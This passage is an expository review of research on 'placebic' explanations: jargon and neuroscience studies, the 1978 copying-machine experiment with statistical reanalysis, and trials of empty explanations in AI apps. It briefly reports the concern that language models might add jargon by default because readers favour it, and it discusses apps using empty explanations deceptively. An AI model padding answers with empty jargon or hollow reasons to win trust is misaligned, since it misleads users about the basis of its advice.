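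These failures do not prove that the effect is zero, but the 2016 estimate was barely above zero. The 2016 study's only clear result was in psychology, where many other experiments had already found that adding neuroscience to explanations raises their ratings.

### Intuitive dualism

Language Log, a linguistics blog, expressed amazement that anyone is impressed by headlines claiming that some activity "literally changes your brain". Even a fleeting memory must change the brain, so such a claim would be remarkable only if a strict form of dualism, the view that mind and body are separate, were true. Some psychologists think neuroscience appeals to people because they have dualist intuitions, even when they would reject dualism if asked.

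In Scientific American's *People Love the Brain for the Wrong Reasons*, psychologist Iris Berent writes that if thoughts seem immaterial, it is unsettling that thinking about coffee can make an arm reach for a mug. She argues that explaining the movement in terms of the brain removes the discomfort, because one part of the body is then moving another.

This account predicts that brain-based explanations should appeal most when what they explain seems least bodily. Sandoboe and Berent (2021), in *The seductive allure of the brain*, tested this in four experiments in which laypeople diagnosed clinical conditions using matched brain and behavioural tests. In one scenario, a clinician wants to know whether a patient who may have autism can follow what someone else believes. The clinician can detect the patient's surprise with either eye-tracking or brain monitoring. Most people preferred the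 brain test, although the two were equally informative. The preference was much weaker when the symptom was sensitivity to noise, which people link more readily to the body.

The pattern fits dualism, but the participants were choosing a test, not judging an explanation. They might also have had an ordinary reason for their choice. It is easy to see that noise is distracting someone, but not that someone holds a false belief, so a brain test could seem more useful for detecting the belief.

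Direct tests on explanations have not supported the dualism theory. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues gave their students a questionnaire on dualism and found no correlation with the appeal of neuroscience, and Hook and Farah also found no link. A defender can fairly reply that a questionnaire measures what people profess, whereas the theory concerns intuitions they may disown, but this makes the theory harder to test. Dualism might still help explain why the effect was strongest in psychology, but it cannot explain why technical terms would improve an explanation of rotting food.

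### Filling a gap

Psychologists had found that jargon made explanations more satisfying, while researchers in science communication had found that it made texts harder to understand. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, reconciled these seemingly conflicting results in nine preregistered experiments with 6,698 participants.

One question was why food waste in landfills increases greenhouse gas emissions. The circular explanation was that the waste undergoes chemical transformations that produce greenhouse gases. The version with jargon named these transformations as "hydrolysis and acidogenesis". A complete explanation was that the waste breaks down into simpler molecules, microorganisms turn these into acids, and bacteria turn the acids into methane.

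The first three experiments, each with more than 730 people, used other topics and compared circular, minimal and complete explanations. A minimal explanation gave part of the mechanism. Some versions added jargon to the plain text, and others replaced plain words with jargon so that the length stayed the same. The table shows how jargon changed ratings on seven-point scales:

| Explanation | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon substituted | Comprehensibility, jargon added | Comprehensibility, jargon substituted |
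|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10 (not significant) | −0.48 |
| Minimal | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

Jargon made explanations more satisfying only when they were circular. Replacing ordinary wording in a circular explanation with jargon made it harder to understand but more satisfying. Length cannot explain this gain, because the jargon replaced existing wording rather than adding to it.

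Cruz and Lombrozo propose that readers notice a gap in a circular explanation and assume that the technical terms fill it. A reader who sees "acidogenesis" supposes that it names the process that turns food into methane, without learning how that happens. A complete explanation has no such gap, so the term only makes the text harder to understand.

To test this, they asked 1,014 people how large the gaps in an explanation were. Jargon made the gaps in circular explanations seem smaller, and had a weaker effect on complete explanations. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through an intermediate step, the smaller perceived gaps accounted for more than half of the gain in satisfaction. On its own, this result is suggestive at best, because the same people gave both ratings within minutes and may have reported smaller gaps because they liked the explanation.

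Jargon made circular explanations more satisfying even when the terms were invented. A few readers would recognise a real term like "hydrolysis" and might have learned something from it, so the next experiment used scrambled terms, in which food waste underwent "dryholysis and egenacidosis". The effect appeared again among 1,012 people who read invented jargon in mock social media posts, where each person rated only one version.

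Jargon may also make explanations more satisfying by making the writer seem expert, but this is probably not the whole cause. Jargon raised ratings of the writer's expertise for both circular and complete explanations, but it raised satisfaction only for circular ones. It is still possible that readers rely on the writer's apparent expertise only when the explanation gives them nothing else to judge.

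Gap-filling also makes sense of the earlier result on plain words. Mentioning "brain scans" may already seem to supply the missing process, leaving little for "fMRI" to add. Gap-filling may also help explain the trouble with reduction. Cruz and Lombrozo compared jargon with a bare restatement, whereas the bad lizard explanation without hormones already included extra details about the species and its mating season, so its readers may have had less of a gap to fill.

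One remaining conflict is that Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found neuroscience improved good explanations of behaviour as much as circular ones. Their good explanations were short and probably left some steps out, but so did Cruz and Lombrozo's minimal explanations, which jargon did not improve. Readers may therefore find something about the brain appealing even when an explanation has no obvious gap, as both the dualist and engine-of-the-mind accounts predict.

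If gap-filling is right, the remark about 400 decision trees would make the farming app's placebic message more satisfying but have no effect on the cold-soil message. None of the nine experiments involved an AI system, so they did not test this prediction.

### Explaining it yourself

If readers are satisfied because they assume the gap in an explanation is filled, making them look for what fills it should reduce their satisfaction. Cruz and Lombrozo tried two ways of making them look.

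In the first, people rated an explanation, tried to answer a follow-up question and then rated the explanation again. Only the complete explanation contained the answer. Going by the reported coefficients, jargon raised satisfaction with circular explanations by about 0.95 points before the question and about 0.55 points after it.

In the second, 512 people read and rated four circular explanations, two with jargon and two without. They then wrote their own explanation of each phenomenon and rated the originals again. Satisfaction fell by 0.42 points for the originals with jargon and rose by 0.13 for those without. The advantage of jargon shrank by about half.

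Forgetting could explain some of this. In the second round, people rated texts they had read several tasks earlier, and if they had forgotten which ones contained jargon, the two sets of ratings would become more similar. The follow-up question came right after each explanation, when people had less time to forget, and it produced a similar though smaller drop.

The writing task also showed how jargon affects people's view of their own knowledge. Before writing, participants predicted how good another person would find their explanation. Cruz and Lombrozo later showed the explanations to 421 new people. In an exploratory analysis of the 374 writers who had made a serious attempt, only 22% of the explanations written after reading jargon still contained any. For the other 78%, the comparison with explanations written after reading plain text came out as follows:

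| Measure | Advantage from having read jargon |
|---|---|
| Writers' prediction before writing | +0.79 |
| Writers' judgement after writing | +0.16 |
| New readers' judgement | +0.14 (not significant) |

Reading jargon made these writers expect a better reception for their explanations than reading plain text did, but new readers saw no clear difference. Most of the difference in expectations disappeared once the writers had written their explanations. Contrary to Cruz and Lombrozo's prediction, the writers underestimated how good others would find their explanations, whether or not they had read jargon. New readers rated the few explanations that kept the jargon 0.92 points higher than those in the comparison group. Writers who reproduce technical terms without understanding them can therefore pass the effect on to their own readers.

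### An error or reasonable deference?

In one sense, readers who prefer the technical version are making a mistake. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins showed people a good and a bad explanation and asked which was more satisfying. People could also answer that both were equal. They chose the good explanation 63.5% of the time when neither mentioned the brain and 72.0% when both did. When only the bad explanation mentioned the brain, they chose the good one 51.7% of the time, a drop that came mostly from the undergraduate participants. One participant found an explanation more factual "because it is talking about brain parts and stuff".

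These people could tell a good explanation from a bad one, but the irrelevant detail made this harder. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues also told their students that the explanations varied in quality and asked them to judge logical soundness, which trust in experts does not establish.

Nobody can check most of science personally, and Cruz and Lombrozo argue that it isn't necessarily irrational for readers to rate an explanation more highly than their own understanding of it. A reader can treat an unfamiliar term as a placeholder for knowledge that someone else has. The reader may also infer from the term that the phenomenon has an underlying cause or is complicated. In their first three experiments, jargon made people more inclined to consult an expert before deciding whether an explanation was true, which is usually sensible.

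Looking for a lower-level cause is also generally a good habit. In the University of Pennsylvania's *People Prefer Explanations That Refer to a More Fundamental Science*, Weisberg notes that anyone explaining how a car works must at some point move from the whole car to its parts. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins say that a taste for reductive explanations is "not in itself an error", since many such explanations are good, although the ones in their experiments had the form without the content.

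The two views partly concern different judgements. Deference accounts for why people conclude from technical wording that someone probably understands the subject, which is a fair conclusion at least where people who use technical terms usually know what they mean. It does not account for why participants also tended to conclude that they could now explain the subject better themselves. Technical wording does not justify that conclusion. Jargon raised participants' predictions before they wrote their explanations, but did not clearly improve what most of them wrote.

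Even the first depends on writers not adding jargon just because readers like it. Cruz and Lombrozo raise this concern about language models, which might learn from their training data that people favour jargon and include it by default. Their experiments did not test whether models do this.

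## The copying-machine experiment and the word "because"

The best-known study of empty reasons measured what people did, unlike the experiments on neuroscience and jargon, in which people read explanations and rated them. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, recorded whether people at a copying machine would let a stranger go first, and whether the stranger's reason made a difference. AI researchers later adopted the paper's word "placebic". Writers on persuasion concluded from it that people say yes when they hear "because", but the experiment supports that only for small favours, and even there the evidence is weak.

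### Three ways to ask

The experiment took place at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York, with 68 men and 52 women who had come to make copies. An experimenter sat at a table within sight of the machine. When someone had put their papers on it and was about to pay, the experimenter walked over and asked to go first, using one of three wordings:

- No reason: "Excuse me, I have 5 pages. May I use the xerox machine?"
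- Placebic reason: the same request, followed by "because I have to make copies".
- Real reason: the same request, followed by "because I'm in a rush".

The experimenter asked to copy either 5 or 20 pages. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more. Waiting for 20 pages was therefore a small favour for someone with 50 pages to do, and waiting for 5 was a large one for someone with 3.

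These are the shares of people who agreed:

| | No reason | Placebic reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) |
| Large favour | 24% (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) |
| Both combined | 37.5% (15 of 40) | 50% (20 of 40) | 62.5% (25 of 40) |

For small favours, giving an empty reason instead of none raised the share of people who agreed by 33 percentage points, and a real reason added less than one point more. An empty reason made no difference for large favours, but a real one raised agreement by 18 points.

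### The script account

Langer and colleagues explained the small-favour results with the idea of a script, a familiar sequence of events that people can act out without attending to the details. People often hear requests that come with a reason, and often grant them. On their account, the person at the copier recognises the form of such a request and follows the rule "Favor X + Reason Y → Comply". The rule requires something in the place of Y, but the content of Y does not matter.

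If people take in what the stranger tells them, the placebic wording should work no better than giving no reason, because the two requests carry the same information. If they follow the script, the placebic wording should work as well as the real reason.

A large favour should stop people from following the script. Someone facing a long wait has a motive to listen closely to the words, and will then notice that needing to make copies is no reason to go first. The placebic wording should therefore work no better than giving no reason, and only the real reason should help. Langer and colleagues predicted this as well, and the large-favour results fit the prediction.

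According to the script account, people never judge whether the empty reason is a good one. *Matters of mind* (1992), in which Langer later restated the idea, describes mindlessness as relying too much on categories drawn in the past, which leaves a person oblivious to what is new in a situation.

However, people's answers do not show whether they were thinking. Langer and colleagues conceded that the people at the copier may have been thinking about something other than the reason. In Language Log's *Generalization and truth* (2009), the linguist Mark Liberman noted that the request without a reason was also the shortest. He added that the placebic request was so odd that people may have granted a small favour out of pity, bemusement or reluctance to argue.

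Courtesy could also produce the same results. Someone thinking clearly might treat any attempt at a reason as polite, and consider politeness enough for a short wait but not for a long one.

### A difference of five people

For small favours, 14 of 15 people agreed to the placebic request and nine of 15 agreed to the request without a reason, so the famous effect amounts to five people. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves such a difference, is

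√(0.60 × 0.40 / 15 + 0.93 × 0.07 / 15) ≈ 0.14

The gap of 0.33 is a little over two standard errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.61, so the true effect could be anywhere from slight to very large. The standard-error formula is also unreliable for groups this small. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives a p-value of about .08.

The paper does report a significant result for small favours (F(1, 114) = 6.35, p < .05). But that test pooled the placebic and real-reason groups and compared them with the no-reason group. Few people would doubt that a real reason helps, and including that group made the evidence for the placebic reason look stronger than it was.

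To show that the placebic effect depends on the size of the favour, a researcher has to compare the gap for small favours with the gap for large ones:

(0.93 − 0.60) − (0.24 − 0.24) = 0.33

This estimate, called an interaction, combines the uncertainty of four groups instead of two. Its standard error is about 0.19, and its 95% confidence interval is −0.03 to 0.70. The results are therefore consistent with the effect vanishing when the favour is large, but they do not establish it. Langer and colleagues reported overall effects of wording, favour size and experimenter, but no interaction between wording and favour size.

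Even with small and large favours combined, the evidence for the placebic wording is weak, since it leads the request with no reason by 12.5 percentage points with a standard error of 11. The overall effect of wording is also borderline. The paper's F(2, 108) = 3.02 corresponds to a p-value of about .053, slightly above the .05 limit it reports.

The evidence that placebic reasons work as well as real ones is no stronger. Because 93% of people agreed to the placebic request, a real reason could raise agreement by seven points at most. The 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −14 to +15 points, so an equivalence test would succeed only with a very wide margin. For large favours, the difference between the real reason and the other two wordings was also not statistically significant (p between .05 and .10).

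Favour size clearly affected compliance, with 83% of people agreeing to small favours and 30% to large ones. But the size of the favour depended partly on how many pages people had brought, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Language Log points out that students, faculty and office staff probably brought different amounts of copying and worked under different time pressures.

Another weakness was that the man who ran half the sessions knew the hypotheses, while the woman who ran the other half did not. People agreed more often when the woman asked, though Langer and colleagues found no sign that the effect of the wording differed between the two experimenters.

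### Senseless letters and memos

Two further experiments in the same paper tested scripts in writing. In the first, Langer and colleagues posted a pointless five-item questionnaire to 40 Manhattan physicians and 40 people from the telephone directory. The cover letter either requested or demanded its return, and was either signed or unsigned. The researchers assumed that requests were usually signed and demands usually unsigned. Among physicians, 55% returned the questionnaire when the letter had a usual form and 32% when it did not. Among the others, 20% returned it when the form was usual and 37% when it was not. Langer and colleagues had expected the form to matter only for people who had more experience of such letters, and they suggested afterwards that the others might be used to different forms.

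For the other experiment, they first collected 83 memos from the wastepaper baskets of 20 secretaries to find out what was usual, and found that 68% were unsigned requests. They then sent 40 secretaries a memo that asked them only to return it to Room 238, which did not exist. Nine of the ten who got an unsigned request sent it back, compared with 18 of the 30 who got a memo in another form. The reported t(38) = 1.78 is significant only in a one-sided test.

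Langer and colleagues argued that a thoughtful reader would not have responded, but this is doubtful for the secretaries. Returning a sheet of paper by internal mail takes almost no effort, and an employee can sensibly assume that a colleague has some reason for asking. Even unusual memos had a high return rate of 60%, which is as consistent with that assumption as with mindlessness.

### Bad reasons at the copier

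Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, used the same method to test whether a poor reason works as well as a good one, as it should if only the form of a reason counts. In the first study, experimenters approached 82 people at copying machines. Fewer people agreed when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than "because I feel really sick". According to Folkes, the important difference between the reasons is whether the speaker can control the cause.

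Two more studies at copying machines, with 42 and 96 people, compared controllable reasons with the requests from 1978. People agreed less often when the reason was controllable, and neither study reproduced the 1978 results. In a fourth study, Folkes gave 69 undergraduates instructions meant to make them think harder about the requests, and concluded from their pattern of answers that people do process such requests in depth.

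These results count heavily against the idea that any words after "because" will do, but less against the original claim about empty reasons. "I don't want to wait" is not placebic, because it tells the listener that the stranger has no special need. It may also sound rude. The study that failed to reproduce the 1978 results split 42 people between several wordings, and with such small groups it could easily have missed a real effect.

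Langer, Chanowitz and Blank replied in the same journal that Folkes's results had not changed their view that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not", and that the larger task was to specify when each occurs. This is consistent with their 1978 paper, in which they predicted no placebic effect for large favours. But a theory that allows both outcomes can be tested only if it specifies in advance which one to expect. In 1978 they had proposed that the size of the favour determines the outcome, and their evidence for this was the interaction of 0.33, with a standard error of 0.19.

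### Later replications

Heino, Knittle and colleagues (2018) give the fullest account of later replication attempts in a Finnish health study, *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use*. They knew of only one published direct replication, by Key, Edlund and co-workers in 2009. It reproduced the overall effect, as both placebic and real reasons produced much more compliance than no reason. However, Key and co-workers excluded 34 of their 163 participants, about a fifth of the sample, and excluding that many can shift a result considerably. The remaining 129 were barely more than the 120 in the original experiment.

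Heino and colleagues also converted the results of several studies to standard deviations. Two of the studies, by Slugoski in 1995 and Pollock and co-workers in 1998, were conceptual replications, which test the same idea with a different procedure. The last row of the table comes from Heino and colleagues' own text-message trial.

| Study | Comparison with no reason | Effect on compliance |
|---|---|---|
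| Langer and colleagues | Small favour | 0.87 |
| Langer and colleagues | Large favour | 0.13 |
| Folkes | All reasons combined | −0.03 |
| Slugoski | Request that seemed small | 0.15 |
| Slugoski | Request that seemed large | 0.21 |
| Pollock and co-workers | Small request | 0.22, or 0.43 with an extra persuasion group |
| Key and co-workers | Placebic reason | 0.67 |
| Key and co-workers | Real reason | 0.69 |
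| Heino and colleagues | Reasons in text messages | 0.04 |

Most of the later estimates are positive but far below 0.87. Slugoski's figures also count against the script account, because reasons helped slightly more when the request seemed large. Several rows combine placebic with real reasons, so they are evidence about whether reasons help at all, not about whether empty ones do. The figure for Folkes combines reasons that people found good with reasons they found bad, so an average near zero could hide effects in both directions.

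In the text-message trial, students at Finnish vocational schools had agreed to wear a motion sensor for a week. The 280 who accepted daily reminders received either a plain reminder or one that opened with a reason, such as "Because your participation is precious". Those who got reasons wore the sensor for an average of 4,550 minutes, and the others for 4,480. An equivalence test placed the difference within 0.3 standard deviations of zero. Heino and colleagues had recruited a second wave of students after seeing no difference in the first, which complicates the interpretation of the p-values, but a Bayesian analysis also favoured no difference.

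This is good evidence against the idea that "because" is persuasive in general, but it does not closely test the 1978 claim. The students had already decided to take part, no stranger stood waiting for an answer, and wearing a sensor all day is a larger favour than waiting while someone copies five pages. The reasons were also vague rather than empty.

No large direct replication of this experiment is on record. FORRT's *Studies published in the 1970s*, part of the online atlas that recorded the failed replication on reductive detail, covers 64 studies but not the copying-machine experiment. That absence proves little, because the atlas evidently lacks the 2009 replication too. A proper test would need many more people than any of these studies had. If the true gap for small favours were half the 1978 estimate, researchers would need about 120 people per wording, compared with 15 in the 1978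 experiment, for an 80% chance of detecting it.

### How the large favours dropped out of the story

The experiment became famous in a simpler form. In the 2003 published version of his Nobel lecture, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote that people rejected plain requests, whereas "almost any statement that had the general form of an explanation was accepted". Language Log compared this claim with the results: people granted 37.5% of plain requests overall, and 60% when the favour was small. They refused half of the placebic requests overall, and 76% when the favour was large.

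One reader of the blog defended Kahneman, arguing that a review article can mention an old experiment only in passing. Kahneman was discussing situations in which people monitor their own thinking loosely, the reader added, so only the small favours were relevant. This excuses leaving out the large favours, but the statement that people rejected plain requests is still wrong, because most people granted them when the favour was small.

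Liberman's deeper objection was that Kahneman had turned a difference in rates between groups into a rule about how people behave. Even for small favours, the placebic reason changed the outcome for about one person in three, and most of the others would have agreed without it.

Other accounts also simplify the experiment. Heino and colleagues quote a well-known book on influence, by Cialdini, Goldstein and Martin, that refers to the "unique motivational influence of the word *because*". The experiment could not isolate that word, since it never tested a reason without it. Heino and colleagues, otherwise careful critics, also describe the small and large favours as five and ten pages. The experimenters asked to copy 5 or 20 pages, and defined the favour as small or large by comparing that number with the other person's pages. Weller's warning about AI explanations does keep the restriction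 to small favours.

### Saying yes to a request and approving of a reason

Nobody asked the people at the copying machine whether "because I have to make copies" was a good reason. They could have found it absurd and still stepped aside, so the experiment measured something closer to reliance than to explanation satisfaction.

People can easily comply with a request that comes with an empty reason without judging the reason to be good. The circular explanations in the 2008 neuroscience study also had the form of a reason but no content, and novices rated them poorly unless they mentioned the brain. The script account would predict this, because asking people to judge a reason directs their attention to its content.

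Following a script also differs from the gap-filling that Cruz and Lombrozo proposed for jargon. People must pay enough attention to notice a gap before they can fill it, and someone following a script doesn't. The two accounts suggest different remedies. Raising the stakes should be enough to stop people from following a script, whereas readers impressed by jargon may need to try explaining the phenomenon themselves.

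The copying-machine request also differs from an AI recommendation in who benefits. The stranger wanted a favour, and refusing meant turning someone down face to face. A farmer can ignore an app's advice without offending anyone, and stands to lose the crop by following bad advice. By the 1978 paper's reasoning, deciding whether to follow the advice resembles deciding whether to grant a large favour, for which the placebic reason made no difference.

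## Placebic reasons in a nutrition app and other early AI studies

In 2019, Eiband and colleagues adapted the copying-machine experiment to AI, to their knowledge for the first time. Instead of a stranger asking a favour, a diet app recommended a meal. Because the empty reason had seemed to work only for small favours, they chose an app whose bad advice would have only minor consequences for users. They concluded that placebic explanations may produce about as much trust as real ones. The study had only ten people per arm, but later papers on placebic explanations regularly cite this result.

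### A diet plan for someone's mother

The 30 participants were Germans aged 22 to 43, all with a background in IT. In the lab, each got a phone with the app and a fictional scenario in which their mother, a 47-year-old nurse weighing 78 kg, wanted to lose 4 to 6 kg in three months. She liked salad least and preferred to eat something else, as long as this did not affect the result too much. Planning for a mother kept the participants' own tastes out of their choices.

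The app asked for the mother's details, then showed one recommended meal and two alternatives for each of breakfast, lunch and dinner. The recommended lunch was always a salad. No algorithm was running, because the researchers had fixed the screens in advance, so even the "real" explanations described a calculation that never took place. These are the two sets of wordings, translated and shortened:

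| Point in the app | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|
| First request for details | They are "necessary for the algorithm". | The algorithm uses them to work out calorie and nutrient needs and build a plan that reaches the goal. |
| Age, weight and height | The algorithm takes them into account. | The algorithm uses them to calculate numbers such as minimum calories and body mass index, which shape the plan. |
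| Diet goal | The algorithm can then adjust the plan. | The algorithm can then take the goal into account for the plan and its nutritional values. |
| Choice of meals | The recommended meal will give the best result, because the algorithm calculated it. | The recommended meal will give the best result, because its calories and nutritional values come from a calculation based on personal details. |

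The real version also showed how certain the system was about a recommendation. Otherwise, the two versions are similar. For the diet goal, the real wording adds only a mention of nutritional values, and none of these real texts explains why a salad is a better choice than the other two lunches. If people responded similarly to both versions, it may be partly because the real explanations also had little content.

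### How similar was the trust?

After choosing the meals, participants rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed with a list of statements. The table shows how many of the ten people in each arm agreed, with the number who strongly agreed in brackets.

| Statement (shortened) | None | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm provides truthful information | 3 (1) | 10 (1) | 8 (2) |
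| The information is believable | 6 (1) | 9 (1) | 10 (1) |
| The app and its algorithm are trustworthy | 3 (0) | 8 (1) | 9 (4) |
| The algorithm helps me achieve my goals | 4 (0) | 6 (0) | 9 (0) |
| I trust the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 (0) | 9 (3) | 10 (6) |
| I understood how the algorithm processed the data | 2 (0) | 8 (0) | 6 (4) |
| The explanations made the algorithm more understandable | 1 (0) | 8 (2) | 9 (6) |
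| The scope and content of the explanations were just right | 1 (0) | 8 (1) | 8 (3) |

The low figures for the no-explanation arm in the last two rows mean little, since these people had no explanations to rate.

Eiband and colleagues described the answers without significance tests because the groups were so small. For the fifth row, which covers trust most directly, Fisher's exact test comparing no explanation (2 of 10) with the placebic version (9 of 10) gives a p-value of about .005. For a sample of 20 people, that is strong evidence that something in the placebic version raised self-reported trust.

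The evidence that the placebic and real versions raised trust equally is much weaker. Nine people agreed in one arm and ten in the other, but six strongly agreed in the real arm and three in the placebic arm. The pattern is the same across the whole table. Of the 80 answers in each arm, 66 expressed agreement in the placebic arm and 69 in the real arm, but only 9 expressed strong agreement in the placebic arm, compared with 26 in the real arm. Eiband and colleagues compared medians, which can easily miss such a difference. When nearly everyone agrees, the median is 4 whether one person in ten strongly agrees or four in ten do.

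Scored from 1 to 5, answers to the direct trust question average 2.9 with no explanation, 4.2 with the placebic version and 4.6 with the real one. The presence effect is therefore 1.3 points and the content effect 0.4. The 90% confidence interval for the content effect runs from about −0.05 to 0.85. It includes zero, so the real explanations may have added nothing, but an equivalence test with a margin of half a point would fail because the interval extends well past that. An effect of 0.4 points is about 0.7 standard deviations, which would not be trivial. The real explanations could have added at most 0.8 points, because the placebic average was already 4.2.

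Eiband and colleagues wrote that placebic explanations "may" produce similar trust. Some later citations are less cautious. Shymanski and colleagues, for example, write that the study found the same change in trustworthiness for placebic explanations as for real ones.

### The disliked salad

The lunch recommendation tested whether people would follow the app against the mother's wishes. None of the ten people who received no explanation chose the salad, and all ten said it was because the mother disliked it. Four of the ten people given a placebic explanation chose it, as did four of the ten given a real one.

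Four of the 10 people in the placebic arm chose the salad, and none of the 10 in the no-explanation arm did. If the wording made no difference, any four of the 20 people were equally likely to be the ones who chose it. Of the 4,845 possible groups of four, 210 are entirely in the placebic arm, so chance would produce this split 4.3% of the time. Counting the reverse split as well gives a two-sided exact p-value of .087, which is above the usual .05 threshold.

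Comparing the no-explanation arm with the other two arms combined, 0 of 10 against 8 of 20, lowers the p-value to about .03. But this pools the two kinds of explanation, as the 1978 paper did, which makes the evidence for the placebic one look stronger than it is. The tie between the placebic and real arms is also weak evidence that they work equally well, because with ten people in each, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 43 percentage points either way.

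The wording is a bigger problem than the numbers. The placebic text gave an empty reason, but it also promised that the recommended meal would produce the best result. Eiband and colleagues list this promise among the explanations and describe the no-explanation app as having none, so people using that app presumably saw the salad recommendation without the promise.

Participants could have guessed from the recommendation that the salad was the best choice. But the app also offered two alternatives that might have been nearly as good, and the mother was willing to eat salad only if avoiding it would affect the result too much. Participants therefore needed to know whether the alternatives were worse. The placebic text told them that the salad was better, so it was not entirely placebic for this decision.

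The reasons people gave fit this reading. All four who chose the salad in the placebic arm wanted the best possible result for the mother. Three others knew that, according to the algorithm, the salad would give a better result, but they put her preferences first. The last three thought they had too little information to overrule her. The real version included the same promise of a better result, which may be why the two arms matched. The confident promise could also have raised the trust ratings. A fourth arm with the promise but without the "because" clause would have separated the effect of the promise from that of the clause.

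The matching counts also don't show that participants reasoned differently. In the real arm, the four people who chose the salad pointed to the system's high certainty. Five others turned it down despite that certainty, because its advantage over the alternatives seemed too small to justify ignoring the mother's taste. The placebic text contained nothing to help people judge how much better the salad was. It is impossible to say which group chose correctly, because the recommendations were made up and either lunch is defensible in the story.

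### A baseline and a placeholder

Eiband and colleagues' figures support their proposal that future studies include a placebic baseline. The number of people who trusted the app rose from 2 to 10 with real explanations, and to 9 with placebic ones, which had very little content. The baseline would be justified even if placebic explanations worked less well than real ones, because they might still have some effect.

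But useful information can easily slip into the placebic text and weaken the baseline, as the promise about the salad shows. Researchers also disagree about what belongs in the placebic arm. In their 2026 experiment, Lukassen and colleagues used explanations written for a different case. These gave plenty of information about the wrong prediction, so the comparison tests whether the right content is better than the wrong content. Placebic arms of any kind remain uncommon, and Shymanski and colleagues described them as relatively underused in late 2025.

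The other proposal was to use placebic explanations in real products. A personalised app has little data about a new user, so it could show a placebic explanation until it has collected enough for a real one. Eiband and colleagues also compared the deceptive use of empty explanations to "dark patterns", interface designs that trick people into choices they would not otherwise make. The app could instead display a message saying that it has little data about the user so far and has based its suggestion on people of similar age and weight. If true, that explanation would be informative, and it would warn users not to rely too heavily on the advice.

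*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* suggests another honest use of placebic explanations, for people who want only a quick sanity check. A patient may want to hear that a recommended drug treats their condition without hearing about its chemistry. But this explanation is reassuring because it has content that could help a patient notice they had received the wrong drug. The example therefore supports short explanations better than empty ones.

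The closest follow-up to the nutrition study gives designers little reason to use placebic explanations. Ooge and colleagues tested explanations with 37 secondary-school students on Wiski, a mathematics site that recommended exercises. The placebic explanation said only that an exercise was recommended "because this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated". The real explanation showed the estimated number of attempts the student would need and the number other students had taken.

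Students who saw the placebic message did not trust the site significantly more than those who saw no reason. In this sample, their median ratings of its competence and integrity were the lowest of the three groups. Ooge and colleagues therefore advise against using placebic explanations as placeholders, although they support using them as baselines for comparison.

The students did accept more recommendations with the placebic message than with no reason (one-sided p = .039). They may have followed the site's advice without trusting it more. Ooge and colleagues suggest that students given no reason may instead have gone back to the full list of exercises because it showed difficulty levels, which served as a kind of explanation.

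Whether real explanations earned more trust than placebic ones depended on how the researchers measured trust. The group given real explanations scored higher on a combined measure of competence, benevolence, integrity, transparency and willingness to return (one-sided p = .013). On a single question about trust in the recommendations, the placebic group tended to give higher ratings. Each of these groups had 12 students, so neither result is secure. Still, a study that asked only the single question, as many do, would have found no sign that the content of the explanation mattered.

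### Who made the rules

*In AI We Trust?* (Liu, 2021) tested whether the effect of an explanation depends on where an AI system's rules come from. Depending on their group, the 491 participants used a website where AI supposedly detected fake news or assessed personality, using rules either written by people or learned from data. The website gave no explanation, a placebic one or a real one.

People felt less social presence, the sense of dealing with someone, with the system that had learned its own rules, and this made them more uncertain and less trusting. Explanations reduced uncertainty and raised trust, but in different ways for the two kinds of system. Shymanski and colleagues summarise the placebic result as showing that placebic explanations helped when they seemed to come from a human, but not when they seemed to come from a machine. Strictly, both versions were AI systems, and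 they differed in who had made the rules.

Perhaps an empty reason reassures people by suggesting that somebody is responsible for the decision, which is easier to believe when a person wrote the rules. This would fit the copying machine study, where the person giving the reason was present. It could also fit the nutrition app, even though the app's placebic text attributed everything to "the algorithm". Turning height and weight into a calorie target is the sort of task that programmers write rules for, and participants with IT backgrounds may well have assumed that programmers had done so here, although Eiband and colleagues did not ask them.

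Even 491 people is a modest sample for testing whether placebic explanations help more with one type of rule than with the other. An even split puts about 82 people in each combination of rule type and explanation, so the two effects would have to differ by about 0.43 standard deviations for the difference to be statistically significant. Finding an effect for human-made rules and none for learned ones is weaker evidence than finding a clear difference between the two effects.

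A 2022 experiment by Lee and co-workers found a similar pattern with a human decision-maker. A human or AI moderator removed comments from a news site and gave no explanation, a placebic one or a real one. According to Shymanski and colleagues, placebic explanations made human moderators seem less biased but had no such effect for AI moderators.

Without an explanation, the 384 participants suspected an AI moderator of political motives more than a human one. They also suspected the AI more when the remaining comments went against their own opinions. The empty reason did not reduce this suspicion, and that was not because people already thought well of the AI.

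Removing a political comment is also more contentious than suggesting lunch. By the 1978 paper's reasoning, people should pay closer attention to a reason when more is at stake, though this alone would not explain why the placebic reason still helped the human moderator. Both experiments predate the spread of conversational chatbots. If empty reasons work because of social presence, they might help a chatbot more than they helped these systems, but neither experiment tested that.

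### When any reason lowered agreement

Pias, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The Drawback of Insight*, found that explanations could make some people agree less with an AI system. About 225 American adults each saw 60 blurred pictures of objects with labels from a simulated classifier, and each person saw only one style of message. For a picture of a trophy, the message without an explanation was "This is a trophy." The placebic message added "because it looks like a trophy", while the meaningful one mentioned the gold-coloured cup and the square white base.

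The labels were wrong for 12 of the 60 pictures. Wrong labels came with reasons in the same style. For example, the trophy was labeled a medal, and the reason given was that it was circular, gold and hanging from a ribbon. Participants rated their agreement with each label on a seven-point scale.

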